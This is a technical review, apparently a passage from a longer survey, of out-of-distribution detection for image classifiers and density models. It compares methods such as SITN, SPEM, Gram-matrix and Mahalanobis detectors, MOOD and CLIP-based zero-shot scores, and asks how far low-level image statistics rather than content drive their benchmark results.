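| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

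SITN depends on its training data much more than likelihood does. When each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is used in turn as the training set and the other as the out-of-distribution set, SITN's two AUROCs add up to 1.93, compared with 1.09 for likelihood. A score that didn't depend on its training data would total 1. But a high sum doesn't prove that a detector uses image content, because a score that measures only how far an image's smoothness is from the training average could also do well in both directions.

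Within CIFAR-10, SITN's score had little relation to PNG file size, whereas the other three scores depended strongly on it. However, the model does not reliably turn large areas of constant colour into proper noise. When these patches remain visible in $Z$, the first statistic flags the image, even if it is an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. Some of the success on SVHN may come from this fault.

SITN also depends implicitly on a choice of coordinates. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, but the rotation could mix the noise values so thoroughly that an irregular $Z$ would pass both tests. SITN works because the network happens to leave unfamiliar structure in a form that these tests can detect.

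### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon had shown that slight noise makes a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assign low likelihoods to SVHN images. A detector can't add noise only to unfamiliar images, because it hasn't yet identified them. Their method, SPEM, therefore uses a second network to set the amount of noise for each image. This network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, computes features for the test image, and $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between these and the features of any familiar training image. SPEM adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ and then scores the noisy image by its likelihood under a flow. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with 0.80 gets 0.08.

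Kim and Yoon also tried discarding the image. In this version the flow receives only noise, whose strength still depends on the similarity. They compared both versions with a detector that uses $\lambda$ alone:

| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood (ResFlow) | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
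| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The flow does not improve these results. When its input is only noise, its likelihood is an indirect measure of $\lambda$, and giving it the image as well makes detection slightly worse. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone. They conclude that entropy determines likelihood more than content does, and the experiment strongly supports that conclusion, but SPEM's success as a detector comes from the ImageNet classifier.

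One experiment tested whether the flow can help when similarity is less reliable by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that separated the datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.759. With SVHN as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, SPEM raised this to 0.816. But the flow's likelihood reaches 0.997 on that pair without any noise, so the noise destroyed more information than combining the flow with the similarities gained.

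### When the content is similar

Typicality, the ratio to Tiny Images, the last-scale score and SITN all correct much of the failure on SVHN without using class labels. Against CIFAR-100, the ratio does better than the last-scale score, but its general model was trained on Tiny Images, which show many objects that are not in CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues report no result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in their main comparison, and neither do Kim and Yoon.

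Training against outliers improved detection of CIFAR-100 much more. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a penalty that trains the CIFAR-10 model to give Tiny Images a low likelihood relative to the general model. The ratio then reached 0.845 on CIFAR-100 and 0.986 on SVHN. Plain likelihood reached 0.849 on CIFAR-100, so the subtraction was no longer needed there. However, CIFAR-100's images come from Tiny Images, so the model had been trained on outliers from the same source as the test images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the same training gave only 0.598.

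Pretrained features also help, as the 0.914 on ImageNet-O shows. The encoder used for that result was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the thousand treated as in-distribution, so its training data probably included labelled images of some of the "unknown" objects.

Two datasets can be hard to tell apart even when their content differs. Faces have very little in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but SITN separates them poorly. Similarity in the features of an ImageNet classifier separates them almost perfectly.

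## Colour, texture and image style in detectors built on classifiers

Most current OOD detectors compute a score from the outputs or internal features of a trained classifier, not from a model of image density. This avoids the tendency of density models to assign high density to smooth images, but a classifier also takes pixels as input, so colour, texture and sharpness can still affect the score.

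How much a detector built on a classifier responds to colour, texture and image style depends partly on which layers it uses. The early layers of an image classifier respond mainly to edges, colours and small repeating patterns. Later layers combine these into features that help tell the classes apart, and so depend more on what the image shows.

### Confidence, energy and feature distance

The softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel flags an image as out-of-distribution when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Blur or odd colours can lower that probability even for a familiar object. The baseline can also miss an unfamiliar image whose texture or background the classifier associates with one of its classes.

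Energy-based detectors use the classifier's raw outputs, called logits, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $f_j(x)$ as the logit for class $j$, the score is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)},$$

and a higher value means a less familiar image. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 2, so energy also depends on how strongly the network responds overall. Suppose an image has logits of 6, 3 and 0, and a loss of contrast halves them all. The highest probability drops from 0.95 to 0.79 and the energy rises from −6.1 to −3.2, although the image shows the same thing.

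Distance-based detectors measure how far an image's features, usually taken from the layer just before the logits, are from those of the nearest training images or from the average of the nearest class. Every feature counts towards the distance, including any that still vary with style, even though those may have had no effect on the classifier's prediction.

### Gram matrices and texture

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a detector from a standard description of texture. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position. If $F$ is a table with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

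$$G = FF^{\top}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

where $k$ runs over the positions. The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places.

Suppose one channel responds to stripes with values 2, 0, 2, 0 at four positions, and another responds to orange with values 1, 0, 1, 0. Their entry in the Gram matrix is the sum of the products at each position, which is 4. If the orange moves to the other two positions, the entry drops to 0. Rearranging the positions of both channels in the same way changes nothing, so the matrix records that the image has orange stripes but not where they are or what shape they make. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting use Gram matrices for the same reason.

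The detector works as follows:

1. For every class, layer and matrix entry, record the lowest and highest values among the training images that the classifier assigns to that class.
2. For a test image, take the predicted class and measure how far each entry falls outside the recorded range, as a fraction of the limit it crosses. If the highest recorded value is 8, a value of 10 adds 0.25, and a value inside the range adds nothing.
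3. Add up these deviations within each layer, divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out familiar images, and add up the layers.

Sastry and Oore also raise the channel values to powers from 1 to 10 before multiplying them, which gives the strongest responses more weight. The method needs no OOD images for tuning. The table shows its results with a ResNet, a common convolutional classifier. The detection rate is the share of OOD images flagged at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, so random guessing would score 5%.

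| Trained on | OOD dataset | Detection rate | AUROC | AUROC without dividing by layer averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.6% | 0.994 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 32.8% | 0.790 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.4% | 0.961 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 12.1% | 0.678 | 0.755 |

With the same classifier, the softmax baseline detected only 50.5% of the house numbers on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. However, Sastry and Oore state that their method does not work well on near pairs.

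Two of their additional experiments suggest that detection on far pairs depends heavily on low-level patterns. When they built detectors from one block of layers at a time, the lower blocks were much more informative than the higher ones. The other experiment, shown in the last column of the table, omits the division. Layers with more channels, which in a ResNet are the later ones, then probably dominate the total, and the AUROC rises on both near pairs and falls on both far ones. A second classifier, DenseNet, did not show this trade-off clearly.

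Detecting SVHN does not require the correlations between channels. A detector that used only the diagonal of each matrix, which measures how strongly each channel responds on its own, detected 97.8% of the house numbers. For this pair, it seems enough to know how much of each small pattern an image contains.

### Mahalanobis distance at every layer

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured feature distance at every layer instead of only the last. At layer $\ell$, the confidence score for an image with features $f_\ell(x)$ is

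$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c\; -\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\ell,c}$ is the average feature list of class $c$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes. This is the Mahalanobis distance, the same quantity that appears in the log-density of a Gaussian. As with the Gaussian that Just and Ghosal fitted to pixels, a faint difference between two datasets can dominate the score if it lies along a direction in which the familiar images hardly vary.

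Before computing the score, the method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class. It then takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. The weights come from a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns how much each layer helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

In the comparison by Sastry and Oore, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and detected 87.8% of the SVHN images. But its logistic regression had been trained on a sample of SVHN images. If early-layer texture best separates SVHN from CIFAR-10, the regression will learn to rely on it, and its weights may be of little use for other OOD datasets. Sastry and Oore note that these learned detectors do not transfer from one OOD dataset to another, and that performance drops when deliberately altered training images replace the real OOD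 samples.

A detector that leaves out the early layers can still be poor at detecting new classes. On ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of unfamiliar objects, a Mahalanobis detector using only the last feature layer scored 0.648, below the softmax baseline's 0.798.

### Choosing the layer by file size

In *MOOD*, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) use an image's compressed file size to decide how much of a classifier to run. The classifier has five exits at increasing depths, each of which can assign a class. They reason that the early layers are enough to detect easy OOD images. For example, colour might be enough to distinguish a grey MNIST digit from the colour photographs the classifier was trained on.

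The detector compresses the image as a PNG, divides the file size $L(x)$ by the largest size among the familiar images, and picks the exit

$$I(x) = \min\left(\left\lceil 5\,\frac{L(x)}{L_{\max}} \right\rceil,\; 5\right).$$

If the largest file among the familiar images were 3,000 bytes, an MNIST digit of 456 bytes would leave at the first exit, a house number of 1,736 bytes at the third and a CIFAR-10 photograph of 2,271 bytes at the fourth. The detector then computes the image's energy at its exit and subtracts the average energy of familiar images at that exit, so that one threshold works for all five exits.

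This saved 22% of the computation on average across ten OOD datasets and 71% on the simplest. The AUROCs below are for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD dataset | Mean PNG size (bytes) | First exit | Best single exit | Last exit | MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 456 | 0.974 | 0.990 (fifth) | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 1,736 | 0.865 | 0.950 (fourth) | 0.928 | 0.965 |
| STL10 (photographs of objects) | 2,222 | 0.656 | 0.676 (third) | 0.602 | 0.613 |
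| Places365 (scenes) | 2,255 | 0.892 | 0.913 (third) | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| LSUN, resized | 2,695 | 0.941 | 0.961 (second) | 0.941 | 0.933 |

Lin and colleagues say that simple datasets favour early exits and complex ones favour deep exits, but their CIFAR-10 results show the opposite. The best single exit is the last one for MNIST and the second for the resized LSUN images. The LSUN files are probably large because faulty resizing left noise in the images, and an early layer may be well suited to detecting that noise.

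MOOD also does better than any single exit on the five datasets with the smallest files, and worse than the last exit on the two with the largest. This may be because file size affects the score as well as the choice of exit. The adjustment equalises the average energy of the exits but not its spread, so a picture of a house number and a photograph that leave at different exits may still be scored on somewhat different scales.

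MOOD reaches 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on SVHN. The Gram detector reaches 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and has a larger gap between the far and near pairs, although the two detectors used different classifiers. File size could have contributed little to MOOD's 0.84, because CIFAR-100 images average 2,247 bytes, 1% less than CIFAR-10's.

Nine of STL10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so a detector of new classes should score close to 0.5 on it. Treating the whole dataset as OOD favours detectors that respond to how the photographs look. In the STL10 row, the last exit scores closest to 0.5 and the third scores furthest from it, so late layers seem to respond less to the change of source.

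### New classes and new styles

Testing whether a detector responds to content requires both images of new classes in an unchanged style (a semantic shift) and images of familiar classes in a new style (a covariate shift). *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) provides semantic-shift images for classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes.

ImageNet-OOD takes its unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the thousand familiar classes, so that both sets of photographs went through the same collection process. It excludes every class that is a broader or narrower version of a familiar one, such as "frozen dessert" for "ice cream", and all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways. The researchers then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid easily confused pairs such as violin and viola, and another six removing mislabelled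 images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

For the second kind, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the familiar classes in forms such as cartoons, paintings, origami and toys. Some look much less like ordinary photographs than others, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. They therefore measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate image collection. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and computed each subset's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet images.

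At similar distances, three modern detectors, energy, ReAct and ViM, flagged the new styles more readily than the new classes. ReAct limits unusually strong features before computing the energy, while ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which familiar images vary. The researchers fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each dataset. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept was 0.850 to 0.874 for new styles and 0.755 to 0.779 for new classes. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but overlapped for the softmax baseline.

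The starting height is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, which is a fairly indirect summary if the two lines have different slopes. The matching also depends on how one network measures visual distance, and another network might place cartoons further from photographs. But simpler comparisons gave similar results. The next table shows AUROCs averaged over 13 classifiers. In the last column, the restyled familiar objects count as in-distribution, so a value below 0.5 means the detector flags them more readily than new classes.

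| Detector | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes against familiar classes in new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.798 | 0.846 | 0.480 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.876 | 0.389 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.858 | 0.363 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.889 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.901 | 0.462 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.827 | 0.350 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.760 | 0.369 |

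On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's, ViM and ASH-B beat the softmax baseline by 4 to 6 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD this advantage disappears, and the best detector, Max-Cosine, beats the baseline by only 0.9 points. In the images where ViM differed most from the baseline, ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures. ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both kinds of picture, which may explain the two detectors' advantage there.

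The modern detectors reject many restyled images that the classifier gets right, as well as cartoons and sketches that it gets wrong, as classifiers often do, and for which a warning would be useful. At a threshold that catches 75% of the new classes, the softmax baseline rejects 42% of the correctly classified ImageNet-R images, energy 61% and ViM 69%. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the three reject between 18% and 22% of correct predictions.

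Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied seven detectors to five untrained networks with random weights. The detectors flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and rated noisy images as more familiar than clean ones, but performed close to chance on ImageNet-OOD. Because the networks had learned nothing about any dataset, these results show that blur and noise can change the scores through network structure alone. Likelihood shifts in the opposite direction for both blur and noise.

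### Counting restyled objects as familiar

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed adding restyled images of the known classes to the benchmark's in-distribution test set. Under this setup, called full-spectrum detection, a detector loses points for flagging a familiar object in a new style.

This can reverse a dataset's usual role. In their benchmark for digits, the classifier trains on MNIST, and SVHN counts as in-distribution because a house number 7 is still a 7. Fashion-MNIST counts as OOD, although it resembles MNIST in background and style. A detector that relied on smoothness or colour would probably get both datasets wrong. A second benchmark counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images as in-distribution. The third uses chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19. It counts chest X-rays from other hospitals as in-distribution, and its OOD images include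 X-rays of hands.

Energy failed on the digits, where it gave nearly all images scores in the familiar range. Yang, Zhou and Liu designed a score called SEM that tries to subtract the effect of style. Let $x$ stand for the features near the classifier's output, and $x_n$ for the average and standard deviation of every channel in the first layer, which mostly describe style. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to each and compute

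$$\text{SEM} = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n),$$

where a high value means familiar. The reasoning assumes that the late features mix a content part $x_s$ with an independent style part $x_n$, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$ and the subtraction leaves $\log p(x_s)$. They also fine-tune the classifier to make the style statistics of its training images more alike, while pushing away those of artificially altered images.

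They report that SEM clearly outperforms earlier detectors on all three benchmarks. The independence assumption is a weak point, however, as it was for the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues. The following numbers are invented:

| Invented example | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object, usual style | −50 | −10 | −40 |
| Familiar object, new style | −70 | −30 | −40 |
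| New object, usual style | −65 | −10 | −55 |
| New object, new style | −85 | −30 | −55 |

Here the new style lowers both terms by 20, so the subtraction cancels its effect exactly. But if the late features ignored style completely, as one would want from a good classifier, the new object in a new style would have a $\log p(x)$ of −65 and a SEM of −35, and would look more familiar than anything else in the table. Subtracting file size from likelihood causes the same kind of overcorrection. Colour is also sometimes part of the content, as when it distinguishes a lemon from a lime, and subtracting first-layer statistics could remove some of that information.

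### Misleading backgrounds

Backgrounds can act as shortcuts in much the same way as low-level statistics. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose training images often paired a class with one kind of background. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The OOD images show similar backgrounds without a bird.

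Confidence is a poor detection score here. The softmax baseline scored 0.623, whereas distance to the nearest training images scored 0.986. A classifier that has learned to associate water with waterbirds may assign very high confidence to an empty lake and lower confidence to a duck in a forest. The lake may fall on the waterbird side of the class boundary and still be far from every training image.

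Their own method, SPROD, also uses distance. It represents each class by the average features of its images, finds the training images that this average misclassifies, and gives them averages of their own. The duck in the forest then has a nearby reference point, and the waterbird average depends less on water. The AUROCs on all five of their tests were:

| Familiar classes | OOD images | Softmax baseline | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
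|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of bird | Backgrounds without birds | 0.623 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| 2 kinds of car | Backgrounds without cars | 0.385 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| 2 hair colours | Bald men | 0.460 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| 24 animals | Other animals on similar backgrounds | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Misleading cues without the object | 0.831 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

Feature distance has a large advantage only on the bird and car datasets. These images are artificial composites, so a distance-based detector might partly respond to the absence of the pasted object's edges. Feature distance ties with the softmax baseline on 24 animal classes and falls behind it on 100 classes. As Zohrabi and colleagues note, the advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. Separating many classes may force a classifier to learn more about the objects themselves.

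Training the network further on Waterbirds, which has misleading backgrounds, generally made detection worse, especially for distance-based methods. The features that worked best on this dataset came from a network that had not adapted to its backgrounds.

### Unusual features and new classes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment to these scores can fix the underlying problem. Feature-based detectors measure whether an image produces unusual features, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, but neither measures whether the image belongs to a new class.

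The simplest example is a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Using Mahalanobis distance on these features to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537. The detector failed because the features lacked the information it needed, not because it had picked up a shortcut.

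A classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which lowers the classifier's confidence, and confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were so confident about images of striped surfaces that the same scores detected them no better than chance.

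To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both ImageNet and an OOD dataset. They treated its error as irreducible for any feature-based detector. Even for a very large DINOv2 model, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, which corresponds to an AUROC below 0.95. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse. Much of their remaining error came from features that did not help with the dataset being tested, and keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

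Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has a similar limitation. One classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

"Irreducible" is too strong for what the linear test measures, since a nonlinear rule might separate features that a linear one cannot. Still, the cat and dog example is convincing and applies to any detector that depends on a classifier with few classes. Li and colleagues concede that training on many classes generally improves detection.

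Late-layer features carry semantic content even though no one trained them to recognise new classes. The results on ImageNet-OOD are good evidence for this. Its photographs come from the same source as the in-distribution images, and detectors on untrained networks performed at about chance, yet the softmax baseline on trained classifiers reached 0.798. Most of that improvement must come from something the classifiers learned, most likely information about objects, since the image source was held constant.

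A high score on a far pair does not prove that a detector uses a shortcut, since a detector that relied entirely on content should also score well. MOOD's classifier reached 0.928 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN using only its last exit, where file size plays no part, but the score alone does not show how much smoothness contributed.

Even for the Gram detector, the evidence of a shortcut is circumstantial. The detector relies on a description of texture, works best in the lower layers and does poorly on near pairs. These facts all fit a shortcut, but near pairs are also harder for a detector that uses content. A more direct test would change the texture of CIFAR-10 test images, keep those the classifier still labels correctly, and count how many the detector flags.

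## Whether scores on far pairs predict scores on harder pairs

Few papers include such a test, but published results allow a cruder one. If far pairs measured how well detectors recognise unfamiliar content, the detectors that do best on far pairs should also do best on near pairs, where low-level statistics help much less. This holds on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet a detector's rank on far pairs predicts its rank on near pairs poorly, especially among the better detectors.

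A mismatch between rankings on far and harder pairs does not prove that the far scores come from shortcuts, because rankings also change with the training dataset, the amount of training data and the classifier's training method.

### Twenty detectors on near and far datasets

In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 detectors that compute their scores from an already trained classifier. They report each detector's average AUROC over the near datasets and over the far datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the near and far rankings, calculated from those averages, with the number of detectors in brackets. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K, the full thousand-class dataset.

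| In-distribution data | All detectors | Detectors with a near AUROC above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 (20) | 0.91 (16) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 (20) | 0.19 (15) |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.63 (20) | 0.14 (15) |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.42 (19) | −0.17 (15) |

The last column leaves out detectors that do badly on nearly everything, such as RankFeat, which scores 0.51 on the near ImageNet-1K datasets and 0.54 on the far ones. Including them raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among the other detectors. These weak detectors seem to account for most of the relationship between near and far AUROC on ImageNet-1K, which Zhang and colleagues describe as roughly proportional.

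The 0.70 cut-off is arbitrary, and narrowing the range of scores tends to lower a correlation. With only 15 detectors, the three small values are also compatible with a moderate true correlation. Still, they give little reason to trust a far ranking as a guide to a near one. On ImageNet-1K, ViM ranks third on the far datasets and fourteenth on the near ones, while a rescaled version of the softmax baseline ranks thirteenth on the far datasets and third on the near ones. ASH and ReAct, however, take first and second place on both.

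The close match on CIFAR-10 is surprising, given how easily simple statistics separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. This may be because all 20 detectors use the same classifiers, so a score that suits those networks may do well on both near and far datasets, whatever information it uses. Detectors built on other models can do well on far datasets but poorly on near ones. For example, the likelihood ratio to Tiny Images scored above the softmax baseline's far average on SVHN, but well below the baseline's near average on CIFAR-100.

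Far datasets are not always easier than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, nine of the 20 detectors, including energy and the softmax baseline, score higher on the near datasets than on the far ones.

Methods that change the classifier's training show the same split on CIFAR-100. RotPred, which also teaches the network to recognise rotated images, has the highest far score (0.884), but its near score (0.764) is below the softmax baseline's (0.803). Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a collection of unfamiliar images, has the highest near score (0.883) but an unremarkable far score (0.814). Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resemble TinyImageNet, one of the near test sets, so its near score, like RotPred's far score, is not a pure measure of content recognition.

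### Sixteen pairs without a consistent winner

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found that the ranking of detectors depends on the pair of datasets. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and compared three popular detectors on 16 pairs: the softmax baseline, Mahalanobis distance on the last feature layer, and Liang and colleagues' ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence.

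ODIN and Mahalanobis distance each beat the softmax baseline on 14 of the 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is inherently better than the others, which holds the methods to a strict standard, since 14 wins out of 16 is fairly consistent. A second experiment supports this conclusion better. When they trained on only a tenth of the data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on just three pairs, perhaps because estimating its covariance matrix takes many images.

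They also built two small datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals can occur without a difference in image style. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray familiar points. There, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 1 and distance has an AUROC of 0.325.

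### Zero-shot detectors on new datasets

A zero-shot detector needs no training on the familiar images. It uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to measure how well an image matches a piece of text. The user names the known classes, and the detector flags images that match none of them well.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) tested seven such detectors with 17 in-distribution datasets. Each detector accepted more than 80% of the OOD images on at least one dataset, at a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images. The table gives this acceptance rate (lower is better) for four detectors in a follow-up test. Each column uses the OOD datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 provides for it.

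| Detector | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 72.7% | 14.5% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| MCM | 60.0% | 19.4% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 36.1% | 88.7% | 69.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 0.2% |

NegLabel is the best of the four methods on ImageNet-1K and the worst on the other three datasets. Mahalanobis distance is the worst on ImageNet-1K and the best on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

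De la Jara and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to the information each score uses. MaxLogit uses the level, or how well the image matches its best class name. MCM uses sharpness, roughly how far the best match stands above the average. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 to three class names, and another has 0.24, 0.15 and 0.15. The first has a higher level but is less sharp (0.02 against 0.06), so it counts as more familiar than the second under MaxLogit but less familiar under MCM.

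On a dataset of 200 bird species, a bird photo matches many of the species names well, so the overall level of the match scores separates birds from everything else. MaxLogit accepted 2% of the OOD images there, and MCM accepted 23%. NegLabel adds thousands of dictionary words that should describe unfamiliar images. Its weakness is that it picks almost the same words for every familiar dataset, and these suit ImageNet's usual outliers much better than MNIST's.

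Among five detectors that use only the class names, the best one also depended on the vision-language model, differing between three models in seven of 13 comparisons. As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues flag an image if its original score, its level or its sharpness is unusually low for a familiar image. This reduced the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3.

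These results come from changing the familiar dataset, so they are only indirect evidence about near and far pairs. The researchers also reused one pool of OOD images for most of the 17 datasets, without removing images that show a known class. The rankings also reverse in the four columns above, which avoid that problem.

### How close ImageNet's far datasets are

Before OpenOOD, papers on ImageNet usually took their far images from iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and Textures. De la Jara and colleagues checked how far these images are from ImageNet. Their gallery held 25,000 validation images, 25 from each ImageNet class, and they held back another 25 per class for comparison. For each held-back image, and for 5,000 images from each of the four other sources, they used CLIP's features to find the most similar gallery image.

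They then set a similarity threshold that 95% of the held-back ImageNet images passed. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly far images also passed, depending on the source. By this measure, a typical scene or texture image is about as close to something in ImageNet as a new ImageNet photograph is. One photograph of an igloo appears in both Places and ImageNet, in slightly different encodings. The check does not estimate how common such duplicates are.

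The datasets can still be separable, because the check reduces each image to its similarity to one neighbour and ignores how the two differ. Images from two datasets can be close neighbours even when a simple boundary completely separates the datasets. In the same researchers' tests on these four datasets, NegLabel accepted only 26% of the OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images. CLIP's features may also capture little of an image's compression or resizing history, so close neighbours can still differ in low-level statistics.

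### One architecture, trained in 56 ways

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Every version was trained on ImageNet, the familiar dataset, but the image alterations, training schedules and objectives varied. The OOD datasets came in four groups: near, far, extreme (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

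The choice of group explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. Some detectors suited some training methods and not others, and this interaction between detector and classifier explained another 21%, more than either explained alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near group, on which all the detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

ASH, ReAct and SCALE, among others, did best or nearly best with the standard training that most papers use, which suggests their designers had tuned them to it. A ranking of methods on far pairs may therefore not hold for someone who trains the classifier differently. Using a more accurate classifier doesn't solve this. The most accurate of the 56 classifiers, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 0.743, while one with 77.6% accuracy reached 0.897.

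A detector's implementation can also affect its rank. The Gram detector is near the bottom of the OpenOOD v1.5 results on ImageNet-1K, but Krumpl and colleagues used a version closer to the original method, and it had the second-best average rank across their classifiers.

### Benchmarks with fewer differences to exploit

Taking the unfamiliar images from the same dataset as the familiar ones removes differences in file processing. According to Tajwar and colleagues, Ahmed and Courville proposed leaving one class out of training and then testing whether the detector flags its images. If CIFAR-10's ships are left out, the familiar and unfamiliar images are the same size and were collected and resized in the same way. But ships usually appear with water, so a detector can still use colour and background to flag them. The results also depend on which class is left out, and a network pretrained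 on a larger collection may already have been trained on images of ships.

Another approach is to clean up the OOD images. Some outlier datasets for ImageNet contain classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as hayfields with hay, or show known objects by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky. Suppose a tenth of the OOD images show a familiar object and a perfect detector of new objects cannot tell them from in-distribution images. Its AUROC would then be

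$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

A detector that scores 0.99 on such a dataset must be responding to something else.

NINCO (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, with every image checked by hand to exclude ImageNet objects. This check removes the limit that such objects place on a detector's score, but it doesn't remove differences in sharpness, colour or compression. ImageNet-OOD also controls the source of the photographs by drawing them from ImageNet-21K, though many modern networks have trained on that collection.

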